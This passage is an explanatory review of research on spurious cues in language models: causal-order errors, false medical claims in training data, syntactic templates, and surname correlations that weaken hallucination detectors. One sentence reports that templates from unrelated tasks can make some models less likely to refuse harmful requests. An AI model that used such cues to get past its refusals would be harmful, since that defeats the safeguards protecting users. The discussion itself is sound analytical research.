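| X and Y happened in different places | Neither caused the other | 84.5% | 33.3% |
| Without X, Y would not have happened | X caused Y | 29% | 33.3% |
| Without X, Y would still have happened | X did not cause Y | 53.5% | 50% |

The counterfactual statements are the most direct evidence about causes, but the model learned almost nothing from them. Larger models did better with the last kind of statement in the table but still failed to infer from a counterfactual that X had caused Y.

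The models also tended to infer from "X happened before Y" that X caused Y, a mistake known as the *post hoc fallacy*. All three sizes of Llama 2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, made this inference more often than the 33.3 per cent expected from random guessing, and the larger models made it more often than the smaller ones.

That baseline is arguably too low, because a model that correctly rules out "Y caused X" and guesses between the two remaining options would choose "X caused Y" half the time. A second test avoids this problem by offering only "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", both of which are compatible with X coming first. The smallest model chose "X causes Y" for 71 per cent of the pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This is better evidence of the fallacy, but Joshi's group reports this result only for that model.

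In every pair tested, X did cause Y on the hidden map, so the models' answers were true. Their inference was still faulty, because the order of two events is not enough to establish a cause. The test also had no option for "impossible to tell".

The attempted repair added explicit causal statements about some pairs of events to the training scenarios, such as "event10 can cause event12" and "event6 does not cause event8", next to statements about the order of the same events. The model could then learn that one event may precede another without causing it. On pairs with no explicit causal statement, it now chose "neither caused the other" more often than "X caused Y", although that answer was false for these pairs. The extra training made the model less likely to infer causation from order, but more likely to deny causation when the evidence did not support that either.

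### Results for newer models

Llama 2 was released in 2023, and later models are far better at formal causal reasoning. The Corr2Cause benchmark tests whether a model can tell which causal claims, if any, follow from a list of correlations. For example, if A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and no other factors are involved, then A and B must both be causes of C.

The early results on Corr2Cause are a clear case of shortcut learning. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, recount that a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a small language model, reached an F1 score of 95 per cent, which fell to 55 per cent when the testers paraphrased the questions. A fine-tuned GPT-3 fell from 86 to 47 per cent when they renamed the variables. GPT-4, without fine-tuning, scored 29 per cent, not much above the 20 per cent for random answers.

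Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar then tested two models from 2025 that reason before they answer. With a single prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 65. When the researchers split the task into four prompts, one for each stage of a standard method for finding causes, the scores rose to 84 and 80. The single prompt also outlined this method, so the gain over GPT-4 is not due to the models alone. Neither model was fine-tuned on the benchmark, so neither could have learned the wording of its training questions that way.

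Models do less well with everyday language. *ExpliCa* (Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on choosing the connective, such as "so", "because", "then" or "after", that best joined two sentences about events. Even the best models struggled to reach 80 per cent accuracy. The models tended to confuse order in time with cause, and the order in which the sentences appeared strongly affected the results.

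*CLEAR-3K* (2025) tests a related distinction, whether one statement explains another or is merely true and on the same subject. It evaluates 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smaller models were too reluctant to accept a statement as an explanation, and the larger ones were too willing. This is consistent with the results for Llama 2, where the post hoc error grew with model size.

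Models can also infer an effect from data that show none. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 scenarios, each listing 20 to 100 cases, mostly patients who had or had not taken a medicine and had or had not recovered. The recovery rate was the same with and without the treatment, so the best estimate of its effectiveness was zero. Three models from 2024 rated the effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o mini gave an average of 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid the ends of a scale, which would raise every score here, but that could hardly explain an average of 76.

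The closest test of the post hoc fallacy on more recent models comes from Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*. They used two scenarios from an older psychology experiment. In one, an employee notices a surge of emails between the boss and a coworker, and the next day the boss refuses the employee a promotion. The question is how far the coworker may be connected to the refusal, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a great deal"), where 4 means "uncertain". Averaged over both scenarios, the ratings were:

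| Respondent | Average rating |
|---|---|
| People | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6.24 |

GPT-5.2's rating did change with the evidence, falling to 2.55 when the supposed cause came after the effect and rising to 6.98 when the scenario included direct proof of a connection. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average for all nine models tested from 24 to 11 per cent above the human average.

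Mai and colleagues treat any average above 4 as a mistake, which is debatable. A surge of emails the day before a decision is some evidence of a connection, and people also gave ratings above 4. The results show that GPT-5.2 was much more inclined than people to see a connection, but they don't establish what the right rating would have been.

The same model can also err in the other direction. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a test with 100 claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Models labelled each claim valid, invalid or conditional. GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" 92 per cent of the time and rejected only 20 per cent of the invalid claims, compared with 75 per cent for the older GPT-4 Turbo. How readily GPT-5.2 commits to a causal claim therefore seems to depend heavily on the type of question, so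 a single test is weak evidence of its general causal judgment.

### False claims already in the training text

In the experiments on invented events, every training sentence was true. Real training text also contains false causal claims, which a model can repeat without inferring anything. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, measured how common such claims are in medicine. They searched for 12 disputed or debunked claims, most of them about causes or cures, in Dolma, C4 and RedPajama, three public collections of pretraining text.

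For each claim, the team looked for documents in which its two keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", appeared within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o then sorted up to 100 of these documents into those that supported the claim, those that opposed it and those that did neither. From this sample, the team estimated the number of supporting documents in the whole collection. Some of the results for Dolma were:

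| Claim | Supporting share of documents that took a side | Estimated supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% | 27,000 |
| Gerson therapy (a special diet) treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 |
| Fluoride in drinking water causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 |
| Magnet therapy relieves arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 |

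The best-known false claims have the most supporters, but they have also attracted many rebuttals. Obscure claims, such as the one about magnets, have few supporters and even fewer critics. Most of the supporting documents came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few came from peer-reviewed research. Removing such documents before training might make a model less likely to repeat the claims, but it would not prevent the post hoc fallacy. Llama 2 made that error after training on true statements, and the asthma rule likewise came from accurate hospital records.

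Jia and colleagues also put the 12 claims to four general-purpose models, the largest of which had 11 billion parameters. When asked directly whether there was any evidence for a claim, the models supported it in 10 per cent of their answers and denied it in 85 per cent. When the question took the claim for granted, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?", support rose to 31 per cent and denial fell to 54 per cent. All four models correctly answered the direct question about chelation, a treatment that removes metals from the body. But when the question assumed that it worked, one of them, Google's Flan-T5, stated that doctors use it for cancer. Models with extra medical training did no better overall. They supported 17 per cent of the claims when asked directly and 27 per cent when the question assumed them.

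The wording of the question may act as a spurious cue. On the web, a question about how a treatment works is usually followed by an explanation, because few people ask this about a treatment they consider useless. A model that has learned this pattern would tend to give an explanation whether or not the treatment works. Jia and colleagues did not test this idea, but it would explain why the same models denied a claim when asked one question and supported it when asked another.

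It is less clear how much the number of false documents matters. None of the three models with public training data denied the claims about fluoride and magnets, which had the highest shares of supporting documents. Across all the claims, however, the models' support had a correlation of only 0.28 with that share and −0.20 with the estimated number of documents. With so few claims, either figure could be due to chance.

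False beliefs from training can also override what a model is reading. Yamin and colleagues wrote stories that contradicted common knowledge, including one in which a stressful job caused a woman to lose sleep, and the lack of sleep made her happier. A model asked whether the job led to her happiness in the story should answer yes. GPT-4o did well on stories that agreed with common knowledge and poorly on those that contradicted it. The model's prior knowledge in this experiment was mostly sound, but a false claim learned from a health blog could plausibly have the same effect when a model reads a report that contradicts it.

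## Sentence patterns learned as a sign of the subject

The position heuristic depends on the order in which a sentence names two events. A language model may also link the grammatical pattern of a whole sentence with the subject such sentences are usually about. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on data that contained such links, then tested them on facts about one subject phrased in the sentence pattern of another.

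The main example from Shaib's group is the question "Where is Paris located?", which a model correctly answers with "France". The question consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and another verb. If questions about countries usually have this pattern in the training data and other questions seldom do, a model can learn to name a country in response to the pattern alone. It might then answer "France" even when someone uses the pattern to ask about the food of Paris. The group reports that a model also answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning. The group's larger tests support a less striking conclusion.

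### Syntactic templates

A *syntactic template* is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in a body of text. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) found templates with a program that labels each word with its part of speech and counts the most frequent sequences of four to eight labels. The phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" fit the same template, although the only word they share is "a".

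Language models learn templates early in pretraining. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, already predicted templates better than other word sequences at its first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens. About 76 per cent of the templates in model-written text also occurred in the pretraining data, compared with 35 per cent of those in human-written text.

Sentences with the same template, meaning the same parts of speech in the same order, can have different grammatical structures. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) gives an example. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the phrase "with a spoon" belongs with "ate", while in "I liked the twist in the plot", "in the plot" belongs with "the twist".

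Shaib and colleagues call a template spuriously predictive of a subject when it is much more common in text on that subject than in the data as a whole. By Bayes' rule,

P(subject | template) / P(subject) = P(template | subject) / P(template).

If a template is ten times as common in questions about countries as in questions overall, a question that uses it is ten times as likely as the average question to be about countries. Such links can easily arise in fine-tuning data, because developers often build a dataset by inserting thousands of examples into a few templates. FlanV2, a large collection built this way, has a separate set of templates for each task.

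### The synthetic dataset

To control the link completely, Shaib's group built a dataset from facts in Wikipedia. Each fact connects two names through a relation, such as *country* (Paris, France), *genre* or *occupation*. The group gave each relation its own template, so the template always identified the relation and the data contained no minority examples. The final dataset had 21,606 examples covering 17 relations.

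The group kept the sentences deliberately vague. A sentence such as "Paris is located in France" would reveal the relation through its meaning, so every template expressed only that two things were connected. The model's task was to supply the second name. For testing, the group prepared five variants of each prompt, shown here for the country relation:

| Variant | Prompt | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
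| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … | Training wording |
| Synonym | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … | Template and meaning |
| Antonym | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … | Template only |
| Disfluent | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … | Template only |
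| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … | Meaning only |

The *in-domain* test put each pair of names in prompts for its own relation, while the *cross-domain* test put it in prompts for another relation. In the cross-domain test, for example, Paris and France might appear with the genre wording, "in the most straightforward terms", followed by "evidently shares an established relationship with". The vague meaning is the same in both tests, so a model that ignored the template should do equally well on both.

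### Results for OLMo-2

Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2, a later model in the OLMo series, in versions with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the versions that already had training in following instructions:

| Variant | 1B, in-domain | 1B, cross-domain | 7B, in-domain | 7B, cross-domain | 13B, in-domain | 13B, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
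| Exact | 93 | 42 | 92 | 51 | 94 | 40 |
| Synonym | 91 | 40 | 91 | 43 | 93 | 42 |
| Antonym | 90 | 41 | 90 | 49 | 93 | 56 |
| Disfluent | 24 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 | 44 | 75 | 63 | 84 | 50 |

On exact prompts, the largest model's accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 40 per cent when the wording came from another relation. Versions of OLMo-2 without instruction training performed similarly. The drop on exact prompts averaged 51 points across all six models, and neither larger size nor instruction training prevented it.

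In-domain, the antonym prompts scored almost as high as the synonym prompts, and Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning. But the antonym prompt in the example hardly reverses the meaning, since to "lack a detachment" is roughly to be connected. Other antonym prompts do reverse it, such as one stating that the first name "rarely connects to" the second.

The 13B model lost 37 points on antonym prompts in the cross-domain test and 51 on synonym prompts. Shaib's group suggests that the model may rely more on syntax when the meaning is less clear. This seems inconsistent with the figures, because a model that relied more on the template should lose more when the template is wrong.

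### What the nonsense prompts show

Although the words in the disfluent prompts don't make sense, they have the same parts of speech in the same order as the exact prompts. If the models had identified the relation from the template alone, they should have done well on these prompts in-domain, but they got only 13 to 24 per cent right. They also did not do measurably better with the right relation's template than with the wrong one, and the same was true of the three versions without instruction training.

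The models in the controlled experiment were wrong at least 72 per cent of the time on the truly nonsensical prompts, so the answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not typical. Zewe's MIT news article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, says the models often gave the correct answer even when the question was complete nonsense, but this is true at best of the antonym prompts.

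Shaib and colleagues suggest that the models had come to depend on well-formed sentences. The models may instead have learned particular words. Of the nine words that follow "Paris" in the exact prompt, the antonym version keeps four ("is", "to", "a" and "with") in the same places, while the disfluent version keeps only "to". A model that recognised the country relation by its small grammatical words would do well on the antonym prompts and badly on the disfluent ones, as these models did.

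The paraphrases also suggest that specific words affect the model's answers. Although the paraphrases do not follow the template, the 13B model scored 84 per cent on those of the right relation's prompt and 50 per cent on those of another relation's prompt. The country paraphrase keeps the phrase "a fundamental association", so the model may have linked that phrase with countries. The experiment is good evidence that models learn to link a relation with the wording of its prompts, but it does not establish that they link it with the grammar.

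Nor does the study's formal measure separate the two. For each relation, it adds the average probability of the right answer on meaning-breaking prompts (antonym and disfluent) to the average on meaning-preserving ones (exact and synonym). A large gap between the in-domain and cross-domain totals, together with good results on the meaning-preserving prompts, counts as a sign of reliance on syntax. With the 13B model's accuracies in place of probabilities, the totals are

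in-domain: (0.93 + 0.13)/2 + (0.94 + 0.93)/2 = 1.47

cross-domain: (0.56 + 0.24)/2 + (0.40 + 0.42)/2 = 0.81.

About four fifths of the 0.66 gap comes from the meaning-preserving prompts, so a model can have a large gap even if nonsense in the right grammatical pattern hardly ever produces the right answer.

Some of the cross-domain drop comes from the design of the test, because its prompts are vague. In training, the wording was the only sign, apart from the name itself, of which fact to supply. When the 7B model received "United Kingdom" in the country wording, it answered "England", but the test expected "London". The answer was reasonable, because the model had learned that this wording calls for a country. Given the prompt "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", it answered "province" where the test expected "Spain", although a common noun fits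 that sentence better than the name of a country. The experiment shows that a model will use the wording to identify the relation when it has little other information, but not that it would ignore a plain word such as "located".

### Could memorised pairs explain the results?

A model might answer "France" to any sentence about Paris simply because the two names so often occur together. OLMo-2 had seen trillions of tokens before the experiment, so it knew many of the pairs already. Shaib and colleagues reply that each explanation predicts a different pattern of scores:

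| What the model has learned | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| The pair of names | High on all variants | High on all variants |
| The exact prompt | High on exact prompts only | Not needed to identify this case |
| A link between words and the relation | High on exact and synonym, low on antonym and disfluent | Low |
| A link between the template and the relation | High on exact, synonym, antonym and disfluent | Low |

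If memorised pairs explained everything, changing the wording would not matter, but accuracy on exact prompts fell by 41 to 54 points in the three models above. The reply is convincing about those drops, but memorised pairs could still be the source of the models' correct cross-domain answers, including those to 40 to 51 per cent of exact prompts. They could also explain the correct answers to nonsense, such as "France" for "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", because the right template gave no advantage there.

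By the study's criteria, the fine-tuned models don't clearly fit the pattern for syntax. Their antonym scores match it, but their disfluent scores match the pattern for words.

### Tests on existing models

Shaib and colleagues also tested models that they had not fine-tuned themselves, using tasks from FlanV2. One task was to label tweets from a collection called Sentiment140 as positive, negative or neutral. Another was natural language inference, with a dataset called E-SNLI. Only OLMo-2 had definitely trained on these tasks. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers in-domain and then cross-domain:

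| Model | Tweets, synonym | Tweets, disfluent | Inference, synonym | Inference, disfluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 85 → 48 | 15 → 14 | 61 → 46 | 33 → 31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 → 33 | 83 → 56 | 84 → 81 | 60 → 56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 → 44 | 25 → 44 | 53 → 22 | 63 → 50 |
| GPT-4o | 69 → 36 | 50 → 50 | 44 → 21 | 89 → 74 |

OLMo-2 and the two OpenAI models did much worse cross-domain on synonym prompts, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did not, and its inference scores hardly changed cross-domain for any variant. Shaib's group takes this as a sign that Maverick had memorised the answers. But Maverick scored higher on inference prompts that kept their meaning (84 per cent for synonyms and 72 for paraphrases) than on those that did not (53 for antonyms and 60 for disfluent prompts), which is how a model that had simply learned the task would behave.

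The results for two further tasks were also mixed. GPT-4o's score on synonym prompts for summarising news fell from 81 to 38 per cent. Its score on antonym prompts for a common-sense task was almost unchanged, at 67 and 68 per cent. GPT-4o mini's score on antonym prompts for news rose from 47 to 70 per cent.

The group's definition of "in-domain" is a more serious problem. The group had no record of which inputs each model had seen with which wordings, so it ran every input with every wording. It counted a wording as in-domain for an input if the model answered correctly, and as cross-domain if the model didn't. It then measured how well the model did on variants of both kinds of wording.

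This procedure can create a gap even when there is no link between templates and subjects. Suppose a model gets a random half of all combinations of input and wording right. If replacing words with synonyms leaves the outcome unchanged 80 per cent of the time, the model will score 80 per cent "in-domain" and 20 per cent "cross-domain". This 60-point gap would show only that the model is sensitive to wording.

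In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested four models, including Alibaba's newer Qwen3-8B, and found that a single prompt wording is rarely the best or the worst for every example. On average, 54 per cent of the variation in results for individual examples came from how a particular wording combined with a particular example.

The samples also appear to be small. Maverick's in-domain scores for tweets are all multiples of one sixth (33, 50, 67 and 83 per cent), and GPT-4o mini's are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that each score is based on only a few prompts. Small samples may explain some odd results, such as GPT-4o's 89 per cent on nonsensical inference prompts and 44 per cent on synonyms. The scoring method may also have contributed, because it searched the model's output for the right label and so could have counted an answer that mentioned several labels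 as correct.

The antonym prompts are hard to interpret for another reason. One prompt about a tweet was "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" GPT-4o mini replied that the attitude was positive, and this counted as a match with the tweet's original label. The model may have ignored "not" because it recognised the pattern, or it may have assumed the odd wording was a mistake.

This ambiguity can affect results a good deal. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 repeat of a different test, in which altered maths problems had sharply lowered models' scores. The repeat included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Much of the drop disappeared once the testers removed problems in which the supposedly irrelevant additions might have affected the answer.

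Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because nobody outside the companies knows whether those models trained on FlanV2. They also found that templates from unrelated tasks could make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Evidence from later models

There appears to be no published replication on later models, and the original study did not include models that reason before they answer. Related work gives some idea of what a replication might find.

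Large models represent sentence patterns. Acevedo and colleagues studied DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, using short English sentences. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's template from the model's internal values with 85 per cent accuracy. When the team removed the component shared by sentences with the same template, accuracy fell to 10 per cent. After the removal, a sentence's internal values matched those of its paraphrase 90 per cent of the time, up from 85 per cent. A large model could therefore use the template as a cue, but much of the meaning can be recovered without it. The experiment did not test whether the model uses the template when it answers questions.

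In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested whether familiar sentence structures help models solve maths problems. When one of five open models got a problem wrong, the researchers used a language model to rewrite it in the structure of a similar problem that the open model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 24 to 36 per cent for the weakest model and from 85 to 89 per cent for the strongest.

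Williamson and colleagues retested only the failed problems, so accuracy could not fall. The rewriting also made many problems simpler, which could have helped whether or not the structure was familiar. To separate the effects of simplicity and familiarity, an experiment would need to rewrite problems in structures that are equally simple but unfamiliar. It would also need to include problems that the models had already solved.

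## Surnames learned as a sign of personal facts

In Shaib's experiment, sentence patterns predicted what kind of fact would answer a question, but a spurious cue can also predict the fact itself. If most people with a certain surname in the training data come from one city, a language model may confidently name that city when asked about someone with that surname who never appeared in the data. A fluent answer that is false or has no basis is called a *hallucination*. Developers try to catch these with automatic detectors, many of which look for signs of uncertainty in the model. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such detectors still work when the answer comes from a spurious correlation.

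### The invented biographies

Wang's team generated 20,000 fictional people. Each had a first, middle and last name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. A program wrote 50 differently worded texts about each of the first 10,000 people, which served as pretraining data. The other 10,000 never appeared in these texts. The team then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about 5,000 of the first 10,000 people.

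To create a spurious correlation, the team assigned each surname a value of an attribute, such as a birth city. The coefficient ρ is the probability that a person's surname fixes the attribute. In the remaining cases the program picked a value at random from the whole list, which sometimes gave the assigned value anyway. With k possible cities, the assigned city is therefore right for a share of people equal to

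ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

With ρ = 0.9 and 100 cities, the probability of the assigned city is 0.9 + 0.1/100, or 90.1 per cent. A model that has learned the pattern can therefore give that city a probability of about 90 per cent for someone who isn't in its training data. Here again the best predictor uses the cue, which leads to confident errors about people who don't fit the pattern, such as those whose families have moved.

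### Hallucination detectors and AUROC

The detectors in the study use several kinds of evidence:

| Detector | What it measures | Sign of a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found the words of its own answer | High value |
| Entropy | How widely the model spread its probability over possible next words | High value |
| Self-consistency | How often repeated answers to the same question agree | Little agreement |
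| Stated confidence | How sure the model says it is | Low rating |
| Attention score | A summary of the model's attention patterns | High value |
| Linear probe | The model's internal values, read by a small classifier trained on labelled answers | The classifier's verdict |

Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give an example of entropy. A model completes a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates, and gives "raise" a probability of 60 per cent, "cut" 30 and "hold" 10. The entropy is 0.90. If one word had 90 per cent, the entropy would be about 0.4.

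The usual score for a detector is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound answer. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, detected hallucinations by sampling ten answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning and calculating the entropy over the groups. The average AUROC was 0.79. But the method was meant for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and Farquhar and colleagues warned that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

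The surname experiment produces that kind of consistency. With 100 cities, a model that has learned the pattern perfectly would behave as follows when asked about an unknown person:

| ρ | Probability of the assigned city | Perplexity of that answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 4.61 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 1.98 | 2.97 |
| 0.9 | 90.1% | 1.11 | 0.78 |

The perplexities assume that the city's name is a single token. For a city that the model has memorised perfectly, the perplexity is 1 and the entropy is 0. At ρ = 0.9, a guess has a perplexity and entropy close to these values.

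The AUROC is perfect if every memory ranks above every guess, even by a small gap. In practice, a model's confidence in what it has memorised varies. If that confidence is spread evenly between 85 and 100 per cent, a guess at 50.5 per cent ranks below every memory and the AUROC is 1, but a guess at 90.1 per cent ranks below only about two thirds of them and the AUROC falls to 0.66.

### Detection as ρ rises

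Wang and colleagues first trained small models similar to GPT-2 from scratch. They then asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the pretraining data and of invented people, made by changing the middle names of those 2,000. Some hallucination detectors did well when ρ was 0, but their AUROC dropped sharply as ρ rose, and most were of little use at 0.9. The share of hallucinations caught at a 5 per cent false positive rate also fell. The models' answers about invented people increasingly matched the surname pattern, which suggests they were relying on the surname.

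The second experiment is closer to how a company adapts a general model to its own field. The team took SmolLM2-1.7B, a small pretrained model, and trained it further on ordinary web text mixed with the biographies, which another model had rewritten in more natural prose. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all 10,000 people. The detectors again did badly at high values of ρ, so the model's earlier general training had not prevented the problem. The invented people in this test had random names, so the result does not depend on the near-identical names in the first experiment.

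Both experiments count every answer about an invented person as a hallucination, although an invented person has no true birthplace. At ρ = 0.9, the same guess about a new person from the same population would be right nine times out of ten. The experiments therefore measure whether a detector can tell guesses from memories, not wrong answers from right ones. In many uses a guess is unacceptable even if it is usually right, such as when a bank needs the employer on record for a customer.

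Another test used the wording of a question as the cue, much as in the previous section. In the fine-tuning data, questions about a person's profession used a fixed template with a set probability. When the template was not linked to profession, perplexity detected hallucinations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1. As the link grew stronger, perplexity's performance fell sharply, and most other detectors also got worse.

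### Refusal fine-tuning

Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know". In *refusal fine-tuning*, some training questions are about things the model has not learned, and this is the correct response to them. Wang and colleagues added such questions about unknown people to the fine-tuning data. They then tested models with between 100 million and 1 billion parameters on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people. Both groups' names came from the same distribution.

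As ρ rose, the models refused fewer of the questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer of the questions about known people. Larger models did no better. One mid-sized model, examined more closely, rarely gave a wrong answer about a known person. Almost all of its lost accuracy came from replying "I don't know" about people in the training data. It had become worse at telling known people from unknown people, so it made both kinds of mistake.

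One possible reason, which the team did not test, is that when the surname pattern is strong, memorising individuals does little to reduce the model's loss. With 100 cities and ρ = 0, the loss from predicting a person's city without memorising it is 4.61. At ρ = 0.9, it is only 0.10 for anyone who fits the pattern. If the model stores less about each person, it will have less to distinguish a known person from a stranger with the same surname, so training it to refuse questions about one will tend to make it refuse questions about the other.

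Training a model to refuse questions about some attributes of unknown people also did not make it more likely to refuse questions about other attributes. A developer would therefore need refusal examples for every kind of fact that matters.

### Tests on existing models

Wang and colleagues then turned to four existing models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Nobody can set ρ for a model that somebody else has trained, so the team needed a stand-in. It asked each question ten times, took the most common answer, and measured how often the things named in the question and in that answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles:

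similarity = articles that mention both / articles that mention at least one.

If 1,000 articles mention the first thing, 500 mention the second and 100 mention both, the similarity is 100/1,400, or about 0.07. The team sorted the questions into five groups by this figure.

When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the correct answer, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The similarity between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer was 0.0785, about eight times the 0.0099 for the right one. Her profession may have acted as the cue, as a surname did in the invented biographies.

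Stated confidence and self-consistency rose with similarity in all four models. The team also measured detection directly for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Every detector got worse as similarity rose, and most were barely better than guessing in the highest-similarity group. The evidence about GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 is weaker because it consists only of the rise in confidence and consistency. The averages for those two measures appear to include right answers, and a model should be more confident about questions it gets right more often.

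Agreement between repeated answers is a poor guide to correctness in other tests too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared self-consistency with correctness under twelve combinations of conditions. The correlation was positive in all of them but never above 0.6, so a rule that accepts any answer with high agreement would accept many wrong ones.

Wikipedia similarity is a rough proxy for the strength of a spurious correlation, because it can also be high for things linked by a true fact, such as Paris and France. It may also track the type of answer. A year appears in so many articles that its similarity to any one subject is tiny, so questions about dates may collect in the groups with the lowest similarity. A model that doesn't know a date may give a different one each time, which would make errors in those groups easy to detect for reasons unrelated to spurious cues.

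Sorting the questions could also lower the detectors' scores by itself. According to *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction*, part of the reported success of detectors comes from properties of the question, not from information about the model's own knowledge. For instance, a detector may have learned that questions about obscure people usually get wrong answers, which is less useful within a group of similar questions.

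Another study of real facts supports the main finding without using Wikipedia similarity. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, gave two open models 12,293 statements to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model may wrongly answer "Chicago" because the two names so often occur together. To find errors of this type, the team blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If it changed more than it did for the average correct answer, the team classed the error as driven by an association with the subject. The AUROC scores for Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, were:

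| Detector | Errors driven by an association | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Probe of attention | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe of the last position in the text | 0.69 | 0.93 |

Refusal fine-tuning showed a similar difference. A model trained to refuse when it would make an association-driven error refused in 33 per cent of new cases, compared with 82 per cent for a model trained on the other kind of error.

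The sorting method probably accounts for some of this gap. It selects errors in which the subject's name strongly influences the prediction, and such predictions tend to be confident, so a detector based on confidence was bound to perform poorly on them. The method also doesn't establish that each association is spurious. Still, the results fit the surname experiment, and they point to another weakness in the Wikipedia proxy. Association-driven errors made up 14 per cent of all answers about the most popular subjects but 1 per cent of those about the least popular. If Wang's high-similarity groups contain more popular subjects, popularity could explain part of the decline in detection.

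### The trade-off between generalisation and detection

Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that the problem is hard to avoid. The argument replaces the language model with *kernel regression*, a simpler method that predicts the answer at a new point from the answers at similar training points. A function called the kernel defines how similar two points are, and its *bandwidth* sets how far the influence of each training point reaches. Given N training points x with answers y of +1 or −1, the method chooses the function f that minimises

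(1/N) × sum of (f(x) − y)² + λ × (size of f)².

The "size" of f grows as f becomes more jagged, and λ sets how heavily the method penalises it. The sign of f(x) is the predicted answer, and |f(x)| is the confidence. The detector treats an answer as a hallucination if the confidence is below a fixed threshold.

The points lie on a sphere with two kinds of region. In the correlated regions, which cover a share of the sphere close to ρ, 99 per cent of the points have the same answer as their neighbours. The average answer there is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, or −0.98 on the negative side. In the noisy region, +1 and −1 are equally likely and the average is 0, so a model can get those answers right only by memorising them. With a very large training set, the confidence of three kinds of model is roughly:

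| Model | Correlated region: training points | Correlated region: new points | Noisy region: training points | Noisy region: new points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooths over exceptions (λ above 0, fixed bandwidth) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Only memorises (λ = 0, shrinking bandwidth) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Memorises and generalises (λ = 0, suitable kernel) | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |

A model that only memorises has zero confidence for anything new, which makes detection trivial, but it has learned nothing it can apply to new cases. A model that both memorises and generalises is the closest to a language model. A confidence threshold of 0.5 would catch its guesses in the noisy region but accept all of its guesses in the correlated regions.

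The core of the argument does not depend on kernels. To predict well for new points from the same population, a model must come close to the average answer, which is near +1 or −1 wherever the correlation is strong. It must therefore answer confidently about cases it has never seen.

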